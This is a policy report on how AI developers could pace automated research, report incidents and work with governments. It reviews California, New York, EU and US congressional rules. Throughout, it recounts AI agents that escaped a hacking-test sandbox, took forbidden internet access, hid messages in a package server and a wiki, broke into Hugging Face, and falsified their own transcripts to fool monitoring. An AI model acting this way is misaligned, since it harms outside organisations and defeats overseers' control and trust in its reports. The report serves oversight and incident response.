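Staff should usually respond first by capping the computing power that agents can use without supervision. A cap is quick to impose and easy to reverse, and it reduces the number of new changes agents submit while reviewers work through the backlog. Staff should base the cap on how many changes reviewers can handle, because agents may learn to produce more changes with the same computing power.

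Requiring human approval before changes take effect is slower than reviewing them afterward, but it protects more. A company that can't do this for every change should start with changes to training code, monitors, permissions and anything that will shape the next model.

The next step is to delay the start of large training runs until reviewers have caught up. OpenAI's pause after the July break-in showed that a company can stop training for two weeks and then resume. A delay is also the right response to a sudden jump in capability, because it gives staff time to test the current model before they build a better one.

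In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose rules for governments that a company could also adopt for itself. One would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. This would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or align the next model to itself, and staff would have nine months of experience with each model before they relied on it. It would also hold research back considerably, since researchers in December 2026 would be working with models from March. It seems reasonable as a temporary measure while a backlog clears.

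Another of their options would require companies to devote, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serving customers and at least 25% to safety work that they publish. Applying such a rule requires deciding what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, because a company under pressure will otherwise relabel its projects. The same advice applies to a company's own internal cap, since its research teams have the same incentive to relabel.

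The company should brief the government when it imposes a hold, even if it can't yet say whether the acceleration will last. Officials need the measurements, their range of error and the date the company expects to lift the hold. If several companies report the same trend, the government may learn something that no single company could see.

### Why no company wants to pause alone

A company that slows down may hand the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by continuing whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everyone stopped. Companies also have a financial reason not to slow down. According to a commentary on Willison's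 blog (2026), they earn back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive.

More than 1,200 employees of the leading companies made the same point on July 28 in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for a pause, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They argued that no company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026) lists Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and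 Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg among the signatories.

This argument is convincing for a halt of many months. If the most cautious company stopped for a year, the others would reach the same capabilities anyway, and it would have less influence on how they did so. The argument is much less convincing for a hold of two or three weeks. A company working at twice its former speed loses about a month of progress at the old pace when it stops for two weeks. It can recover from that more easily than from a flawed successor model, and some of the lost work would have gone unchecked. If a plan treats every hold as the start of an indefinite pause, managers will resist even holds that would set the company back very little.

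The objection is hardest to answer when it concerns rivalry with China, because American companies can't make Chinese ones slow down. Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. That is probably true, but Chinese companies could still make progress on their own, so the reply supports a moderate slowdown better than a long one.

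Shared limits would reduce the disadvantage to a company that holds back first. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's reasoning. A strength of this proposal is that it ties the pace of research to the state of supervision. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests pretraining loss as a measure that companies could compare.

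The proposed measure, loss per token, needs work. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This would make each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character would remove that distortion, though companies would still need to agree on a common test text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with the company's own loss curve and raised a more basic problem. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, so a company could stay under the limit while its models became much more capable.

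### What published plans cover

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published general policies on how they will evaluate models for severe risks and protect against them. Anthropic's policy comes closest to a trigger for this emergency, because it includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed it. If so, the company crossed its threshold while the public discussion was still about how to measure progress toward it.

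OpenAI's incident protocol deals with individual alerts, such as an agent breaching a security boundary, and a slow build-up of unreviewed work would not trigger it. Its common limits are still a proposal. No developer appears to have published a maximum review backlog, a ceiling on unattended agents' computing power, or the name of the person who would slow the agents down. A company could decide all three without waiting for its rivals, and its review records already contain most of the data it would need to set the backlog limit.

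## Notifying authorities, affected companies and the public

A company can slow its own research without telling anyone outside. But once its model has entered another organisation's systems, or someone has stolen its weights, people outside the company need facts that only the company has, and they need them before it can explain what went wrong.

Under California, New York and European Union law, and under a bill in the US Congress, reports of AI incidents go to a government office. None of these rules requires the company to notify an organisation that the company's model has attacked. A contract or data-breach law may require this, but a plan should put affected organisations near the top of the list of whom to notify regardless.

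### Whom to tell, and in what order

The times below are suggestions, not legal deadlines.

| Whom | When | What they need | What can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident commander, chief executive, heads of security and legal; then the board | First hour; board the same day | What staff have stopped, what is still running, and who outside may be at risk | The cause |
| Affected organisations | As soon as evidence points to them | Stolen passwords, the addresses and accounts the model used, the times, and a contact | Why the model did it |
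| Makers of software the model exploited | Same day | The flaw, and evidence that a model has used it | How the model came to look for it |
| Security agencies and police | Same day if others may be at risk | Signs of the attack that others can search for, and what the model can do | A full chronology |
| Regulators | Within the shortest deadline that might apply | Dates, a plain account, and whether the model is on sale | The root cause |
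| Staff | Same day | Which models they must not use, which records to keep, and where to report what they have seen | Details under investigation |
| The public | Once affected organisations can protect themselves, normally within days | What happened, who is affected, and what they should do | Flaws that nobody has fixed |

The company should notify affected organisations before regulators because those organisations can still limit the damage. They may also have to notify their own customers, and can't write those notices until they know which data was copied. The company should therefore describe the data as exactly as its records allow, even if it can't yet explain why the model copied it.

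Finding the right person to notify can take days. Anthropic had reached only two of the three affected organisations a week after it began searching its records. A plan should list security contacts at the organisations whose systems agents are most likely to reach, such as code hosts and cloud providers.

Software makers need an early warning because their other customers run the same flawed product. OpenAI had warned JFrog, which makes its package server, by July 8. Under its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, OpenAI prefers to report flaws privately and avoids public bug trackers by default. When one of its security engineers finds a flaw, a second reviews the report. This check is sensible in ordinary times but matters less when the company's own logs show the flaw being exploited.

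A company may need to notify more than one board. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the EU's Code of Practice, and that subsidiary's directors oversee the risks there. If nobody tells those directors about a failure until the investigation is over, the people who answer to European regulators will be the last to find out.

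The company should tell staff whether it has filed a report. In California, any employee with reasonable cause to believe the company failed to report a critical safety incident can tell the authorities, and the law protects them from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this gives companies a reason to tell employees about reports they have already filed. Contractors do not have the same protection, although companies often use them to test models for safety.

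### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. In late January, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, so it was unclear then whether the law covered Anthropic.

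Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

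A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

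The law covers models that a company never releases. The risks it addresses include those from developing, storing and using a model, and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed.

Two legal summaries disagree about when California's AI safety law requires companies to report stolen model weights. The Institute for Law & AI quotes wording under which loss of property is enough to require a report. *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, mentions only death or bodily injury. Under the narrower wording, if a spy copied a company's best model, the company would not have to report it until someone was hurt or killed. A plan should treat any theft of weights as reportable and let lawyers determine afterwards whether the law required the report.

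A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the 24-hour deadline will usually apply only when some harm has already happened and more is coming, because the event must first qualify as a critical safety incident.

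According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the report need only give the incident's date, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later. The public can't obtain it through a records request, though the state may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish an anonymised annual summary.

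Large developers have two further duties that bear on in-house models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. They must also publish a framework that includes how they respond to critical safety incidents. The law does not set a particular standard for these disclosures, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

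OpenAI's framework gives little detail about reporting incidents. It lists ways the company might learn of an incident, including from the press, and says staff will assess its severity, investigate it and decide whether the law requires a report. It sets no internal deadlines and does not mention telling affected organisations. It covers models deployed outside the company, but internal ones only "in some cases". Staff are to gather material for a report from the investigation and repairs, which would be hard to do in that order if the deadline were three days.

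### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act will impose a three-day notification deadline from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments align the act with California's law and put the state's financial regulator in charge of enforcement.

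New York's deadline is 72 hours, and it starts earlier than California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York also requires a company to report when it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, whereas California requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred. A company that waits until its investigators are certain could meet California's deadline but miss New York's by weeks.

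New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models developed or operated in the state and exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The word "developed" suggests that the Act covers models that are not on sale. It is less clear whether it covers a model built in San Francisco that a few New York employees use. Because the amended Act closely follows California's, it probably also requires actual harm in most cases.

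### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives two of them, five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code also allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten for a death.

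Companies have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or impose fines until August 2, 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. That was 13 days after OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The duties in Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, so a model that stays in-house may fall outside them. Incidents without measurable damage are also hard to classify. When OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki to pass messages, they stole nothing, and neither of the deadlines reported by The Next Web clearly applied. OpenAI filed a report anyway, and the Commission has confirmed receiving it but will not say when, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the "undue delay" standard.

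On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme for such cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The scheme covers incidents that the law does not, but OpenAI can end it whenever it chooses.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

A bill in the US Congress would not require harm. Representative Moran introduced H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), on June 25, shortly before the break-in. A developer would have seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce, starting when it knew or reasonably believed that one of several things had happened. These include:

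- A model tries to evade oversight, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access.
- Someone steals weights, or makes a credible attempt to.
- A model shows that it can greatly speed up or automate AI research, with serious implications for national security or public safety.
- A serious incident is likely, and only luck or an outsider prevents it.

With the third item, this would be the only one of the four rules aimed at research that moves faster than it can be supervised. The last item addresses near misses, which the other rules mostly do not cover.

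The bill excludes behaviour in tests only if a test designed to elicit the behaviour was its sole cause, the model is not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in ordinary use. OpenAI might have argued that its research model met these conditions, but it could hardly have argued this for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a commercial product.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (LegiScan, 2026) has one sponsor, a Republican, and has not moved past referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Quick passage would not have helped in July. Even if the bill had been enacted on the day it was introduced, it might not have applied until December 22, because the Secretary would first have had 180 days to decide which models it covers. Another bill, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting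 and Security Enhancement Act* (House Science Committee), would set up a voluntary programme instead.

| Rule | In force | Deadline | Covers a model never released? | Requires actual harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes | Yes, except for some deception of the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Probably, if developed or operated in New York | Probably, as in California |
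| EU AI Act and Code | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Disputed | Usually, though a serious security breach may be enough |
| H.R. 9477 | Not law | 7 days | Yes | No |

### Did California require a report on Hugging Face?

Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, California's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the three categories that depend on harm do not apply.

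It is less clear whether the deception category applies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the wording it quotes excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym tests hacking. Agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, which OpenAI would use to check on them, and that could count as subverting the developer's monitoring.

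Snow also spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood Research made the falsified transcripts public. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were small, that the agents mostly aimed to fool an automated scorer, and that none of this showed a greater risk of a disaster on the scale the law describes. The last point is probably its best defence. Even so, whether the exclusion applied was a close enough question that OpenAI would have been wiser to file a short confidential report than to rely on it.

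The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable, but a model attacking another company on its own is much more unusual than an ordinary security breach.

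### When the reports would have been due

The table shows when each report would have been due if the rule had been in force and the event had qualified. The deadlines are counted first from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, and then from three earlier dates. OpenAI has said only that the first sighting was in late May, so May 26 is the earliest plausible date for it.

| Date of discovery | What staff knew | New York: 72 hours | EU Code, security breach: 5 days | H.R. 9477: 7 days | California: 15 days |
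|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 20 | Agents had broken into Hugging Face | July 23 | July 25 | July 27 | August 4 |
| May 26 | An agent was using a message board, and agents had forbidden internet access | May 29 | May 31 | June 2 | June 10 |
| June 27 | Agents were scanning the network and passing messages through the package server | June 30 | July 2 | July 4 | July 12 |
| July 5 | Agents had taken control of the package server | July 8 | July 10 | July 12 | July 20 |

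OpenAI's public statement, at least, came sooner after July 20 than any of these rules would have required. KQED reports that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

The Hugging Face break-in began on July 11, so a report due in May, June or early July would have described only agents getting around OpenAI's own controls. California's law would probably not have required a report, because nobody had suffered harm and there was little sign yet of deception. H.R. 9477 probably would have required one on June 2, 39 days before the break-in. If the takeover of the server on July 5 counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, a report was due on July 10, the day before the break-in.

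An early report might not have prevented anything, because on July 5 OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and would presumably have told a regulator so. But whoever wrote the report would have had to ask how long the agents had been doing this, and might then have learned of the May sighting.

The answer also depends on what counts as a company "discovering" something. One OpenAI team knew about the message board well before the company's incident leaders did. SB 53's reporting section does not specify whose knowledge counts. Courts often treat what employees learn in their work as known to their employer, and under that approach poor internal communication would not extend a company's deadline. A plan should count the deadline from when any employee sees an event that might qualify.

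If the falsified transcripts were what made the incident reportable, the 15-day reporting period would have started later. Outside investigators learned during their last visit, which ended on August 16, that the falsification had succeeded. Counting from that date, the deadline would have been August 31.

### Does EU law cover a test that goes wrong?

By July 31, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacks, according to Reuters (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed in October. The requests sent to leading developers cover, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out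 of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It also wants to know whether the breaches affected organisations based in the EU.

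The companies' main defence is likely to be the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a company places a system on the market or puts it into service. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and OpenAI's research model was not meant for release. Lawyers who spoke about the case in October thought the exemption covered such testing.

This defence may not hold. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes, and Hugging Face's production machines are part of the real world. But OpenAI did not set out to test anything there, so it would be odd to call the escape a real-world test.

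The third route seems the most promising. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was already on sale. If it was on the EU market, OpenAI already had to assess its risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI could answer that the version in the test had reduced safeguards and was not the one it sold. The Commission, and perhaps the courts, would have to decide whether that distinction holds. It is also unclear whether the Commission can fine a company for failing to report in July, before it had the power to impose fines.

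A company writing its plan can't wait to find out whether the law applies. Filing a report within five days takes a few hours of work, and the report can state that the company does not concede the law applies. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to $300 million.

### Reporting before the facts are in

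Anthropic and OpenAI both had to correct mistakes in their early reports. But the basic record of what Anthropic's models had done, and to whom, proved much more accurate than the explanation of why. So a company can report its models' actions early and explain the causes later. California allows amended reports, and H.R. 9477 would require further reports as more information emerged.

Regulators will still eventually want details. A Commission spokesperson said of OpenAI's wiki report that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan. A company can meet this requirement in its first notice by listing what it has already done and giving a date for the rest.

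Lawyers may advise waiting, since anything the company writes could help someone sue or prosecute it. California's attorney general, for example, has announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, but its reporting section does not stop anyone from using them in court. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the law, which also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company therefore takes a legal risk if its early explanation is careless or if it reassures people while leaving out what staff already know.

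H.R. 9477 would make it much harder for lawyers to defend advising a company to delay a report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it. Governments could not use its contents to regulate or penalise the company, though they could still act to prevent a danger or rely on facts they had found independently. Late reporting could cost up to $2 million a day, or $60 million for a month's delay. However, officials who learned of a fault from a company's report might struggle to use it in writing better rules for that company.

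The best reason to delay disclosure is an unpatched flaw. If a company announces how its agents got into a widely used product, criminals can try the same method on everyone who has not yet updated it. This justifies withholding technical details from the public, but not from the software's maker or an organisation that the agents have already entered. The company can announce that a model broke into another company through a software flaw, and withhold the product's name and the method until a fix is available.

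A company could also report too much. If it sent notices about every odd sentence in an agent's reasoning, a small state office would soon stop reading them. Severity levels can prevent this. The company should notify outside parties of any incident in which a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's systems or takes control of the company's own. Less serious incidents can go into a periodic summary like the one California already requires.

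### What a first notice should contain

One person should write a single factual account, and every notice should draw on it. If the legal team writes to Sacramento while the security team writes to the victim, their dates will soon disagree. The account needs:

1. When the incident happened, when staff discovered it, and any earlier warning found so far.
2. What the model did, based on records, with suspicions marked as such.
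3. Whether the model was in testing, in internal use or on sale.
4. What the company has stopped, and what is still running.
5. What the recipient should do now.
6. What the company does not know, and when it will write again.
7. A named person whom the recipient can reach at any hour.

The company adds to this whatever each recipient needs, such as a list of stolen passwords for the victim or an explanation for Cal OES of why the incident qualifies for reporting. It should telephone the victim to agree on a secure way to send the passwords, because an intruder may still be reading the victim's email.

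A first notice to an affected company might read as follows. The incident is invented.

> At 09:10 UTC today we found that AI agents we were testing had entered your file server. They used an employee's password between 02:00 and 05:30 on Saturday and copied at least 300 files. We do not know whether they reached anything else. We stopped every test of this model at 09:40. The model is not on sale. Please cancel the password, which we will give you by phone, and search your records for the three attached addresses. We will write again by 18:00 whether or not we have learned more. Our incident commander is available at any hour on the number below.

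The notice is short enough to write within half an hour of the discovery. It does not explain why the agents did this, because nobody at the company could know yet.

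## Working with governments during an emergency

A company needs officials to do more than receive a report if a foreign state has stolen its model weights, or if a model has copied itself onto rented servers in several countries. The company can't deal with these emergencies alone.

### What a government can add, and what it lacks

Intelligence agencies may learn that a foreign service is planning to steal a model before the theft begins. Wasil and colleagues consider such warnings essential because a government can do little once the weights have been stolen. A government can also compel a cloud provider to cut off a customer, talk to other states, and issue warnings that people take seriously. A power grid operator, for example, will probably act on a call from a national security agency but may not act on one from an AI company it has never dealt with.

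In July, when Hugging Face reported an attack by unidentified AI agents, an official who knew which companies were testing their models' hacking abilities could have helped. The official could have phoned each company that day and asked it to search its outgoing traffic.

Apparently nobody in government had that knowledge. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that no part of the US government oversees the capabilities of in-house models, so national security experts have no established channel for assessing them. It estimates that in early 2026 these models were two months ahead of publicly available ones. The US government's main technical body for advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about $10 million a year, while its British counterpart, AISI, has about $88 million.

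More money would help officials understand a model but would not give them control of it. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems within hours, and an official who had never heard of the model could easily take that long to find out what it was. The company should therefore stop its own systems without waiting for permission, while the government works on everything outside them.

### What to agree beforehand

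| What to settle | A workable arrangement | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Two people on each side, reachable at any hour, who can act without calling a meeting | A call at night reaches a press office |
| Secure channel | Phones and messaging that do not depend on the company's network | Agents or intruders read the response as it happens |
| Cleared staff | Someone with a security clearance on every on-call shift | Officials have a classified warning that they can't pass on |
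| Data to share | A file on each model, samples of its logs, and a rule on whether weights may ever leave the company | Lawyers negotiate terms during the emergency |
| Who leads | The incident commander directs work on the company's systems, and one named agency directs the rest | Several agencies give conflicting instructions |
| Proof of identity | A call-back procedure for any official order | Someone forges an order to stop a model, or to restart one |

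Clearances need the earliest start, because they can take months and foreign citizens on a company's security team usually can't get one.

Who would lead the response is the hardest question for a company to settle, because the US government has not settled it either. Wasil and colleagues asked in 2024 for a clearer division of duties among agencies. Since then, one bill in Congress has proposed sending incident reports to the Commerce Department, and another has proposed giving Homeland Security the power to order shutdowns. Until Congress chooses, a company should ask both departments which of them would take its call in an emergency.

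Wasil and colleagues also suggest that officials regularly interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps every month. The interviews would help officials spot unexpected progress and get to know the researchers before an emergency.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI recently showed how telling the government first can work. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to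 resist quantum computers. Both companies moved up their switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

By then the government had acted on the warning. On December 2 the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to new encryption, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). US officials had also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The companies whose models made the discovery could not have organised a change of encryption across government networks or asked an ally's experts to confidentially check the result.

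This case was easier than a break-in or a theft because nobody had to stop a model and the companies could choose when to go public. Even so, the secret was hard to keep. Three days before the announcement, the agency's public advice suggested that something was wrong. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's account of a Financial Times report. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third may do so soon, and withholding the methods will probably help only for a limited time.

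### The AI Kill Switch Act

The companies cooperated voluntarily in December, but a bill in Congress would let the government give orders. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The Department of Homeland Security would administer the law through its cybersecurity agency.

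The bill applies to a company that operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. To be covered, the company must also offer the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts systems used only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

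A "covered incident" is any of these events, if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend, and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
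- Loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second requires harm, so the department could act before any harm occurred. But the list covers only the behaviour of AI systems. If spies stole a model's weights, or research moved too fast for its supervisors to follow without any model misbehaving, the bill would give the department no power to order anything.

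Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. It would also have to consider requiring a graduated "deployment-corrections framework", a term that O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023. The options include slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities, suspending the model, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill does not mention models derived from the suspect one. It also does not mention training, but an order to stop running a model would halt reinforcement learning, which requires running the model.

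The Secretary of Homeland Security may order a proportionate response after determining that a covered incident has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department then checks that it has, inspecting the site if necessary. The duty to preserve weights would prevent a company from deleting a dangerous model in a panic and losing the best evidence of what went wrong.

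Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would lose more revenue each day by switching it off than it would pay in fines. However, the department could ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, and defying a judge is much riskier than paying a fine.

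### Does the bill reach models used only in-house?

The bill's text supports two readings. Under the broad reading, a company that sells one large model must be able to shut down every AI system it has that passes the $100 million test, because the definition of "covered technology" does not require that anyone outside the company can use it. Under the narrow reading, a company is covered only for the technology it sells. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) takes this view, describing covered systems as those offered to third parties. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also refers to future incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue.

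Under the narrow reading, a powerful new model would be exempt until the January after it had earned $500 million, because that money must come from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Congress is unlikely to want to exempt the newest models, which is a good argument for the broad reading, but a company could still plausibly argue for the narrow one in court. The department could settle the matter, since the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

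The exclusion for testing causes more trouble. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, but its published text is dated July 13, more than a week before OpenAI disclosed its role. The break-in began in a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the department could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left theirs. OpenAI could reply that ExploitGym was "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. If OpenAI is right, the government could act when a model misbehaves while writing code for staff, but not when it escapes from a hacking test and attacks another company. Congress could fix this by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

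At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse. That looks unlikely with so few weeks left. In September the Senate blocked a similar bill from John Kennedy, a Republican (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

The bill has better prospects in the new Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, and House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. President Trump threatened before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, but AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties often agree. Lieu would have to reintroduce the bill, which would be a good time to clarify whether it covers in-house models.

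### Anthropic's draft: ask a court first

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls.

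| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security | A federal court, at the request of the Commerce Department |
| What officials must show | A covered incident has occurred | A catastrophe is an imminent risk |
| Size of harm | None needed for most incidents; otherwise 10 deaths or $100 million | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion |
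| While the company objects | The order stays in force | No order until the court agrees |
| In-house models | Arguable | Probably covered, because the draft applies to use as well as release |

The Kill Switch Act would let officials act only after an incident had occurred, so they could not act on a test result showing that a model was about to become dangerous. Anthropic's draft would let them act before an incident, but only if they could show that a disaster was close.

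That standard is hard to meet. An official could not have shown an imminent risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage at any point during the July break-in. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would also have to make its own detailed case. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model, and it would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running. The high threshold is a more serious problem, because a judge who had found an imminent risk of mass death would presumably consider that harm anyway.

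Calvin also thinks the draft would make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim thinks the draft has useful provisions on containment failures and automated AI research, two dangers that matter especially for in-house models.

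### Speed, due process and misuse

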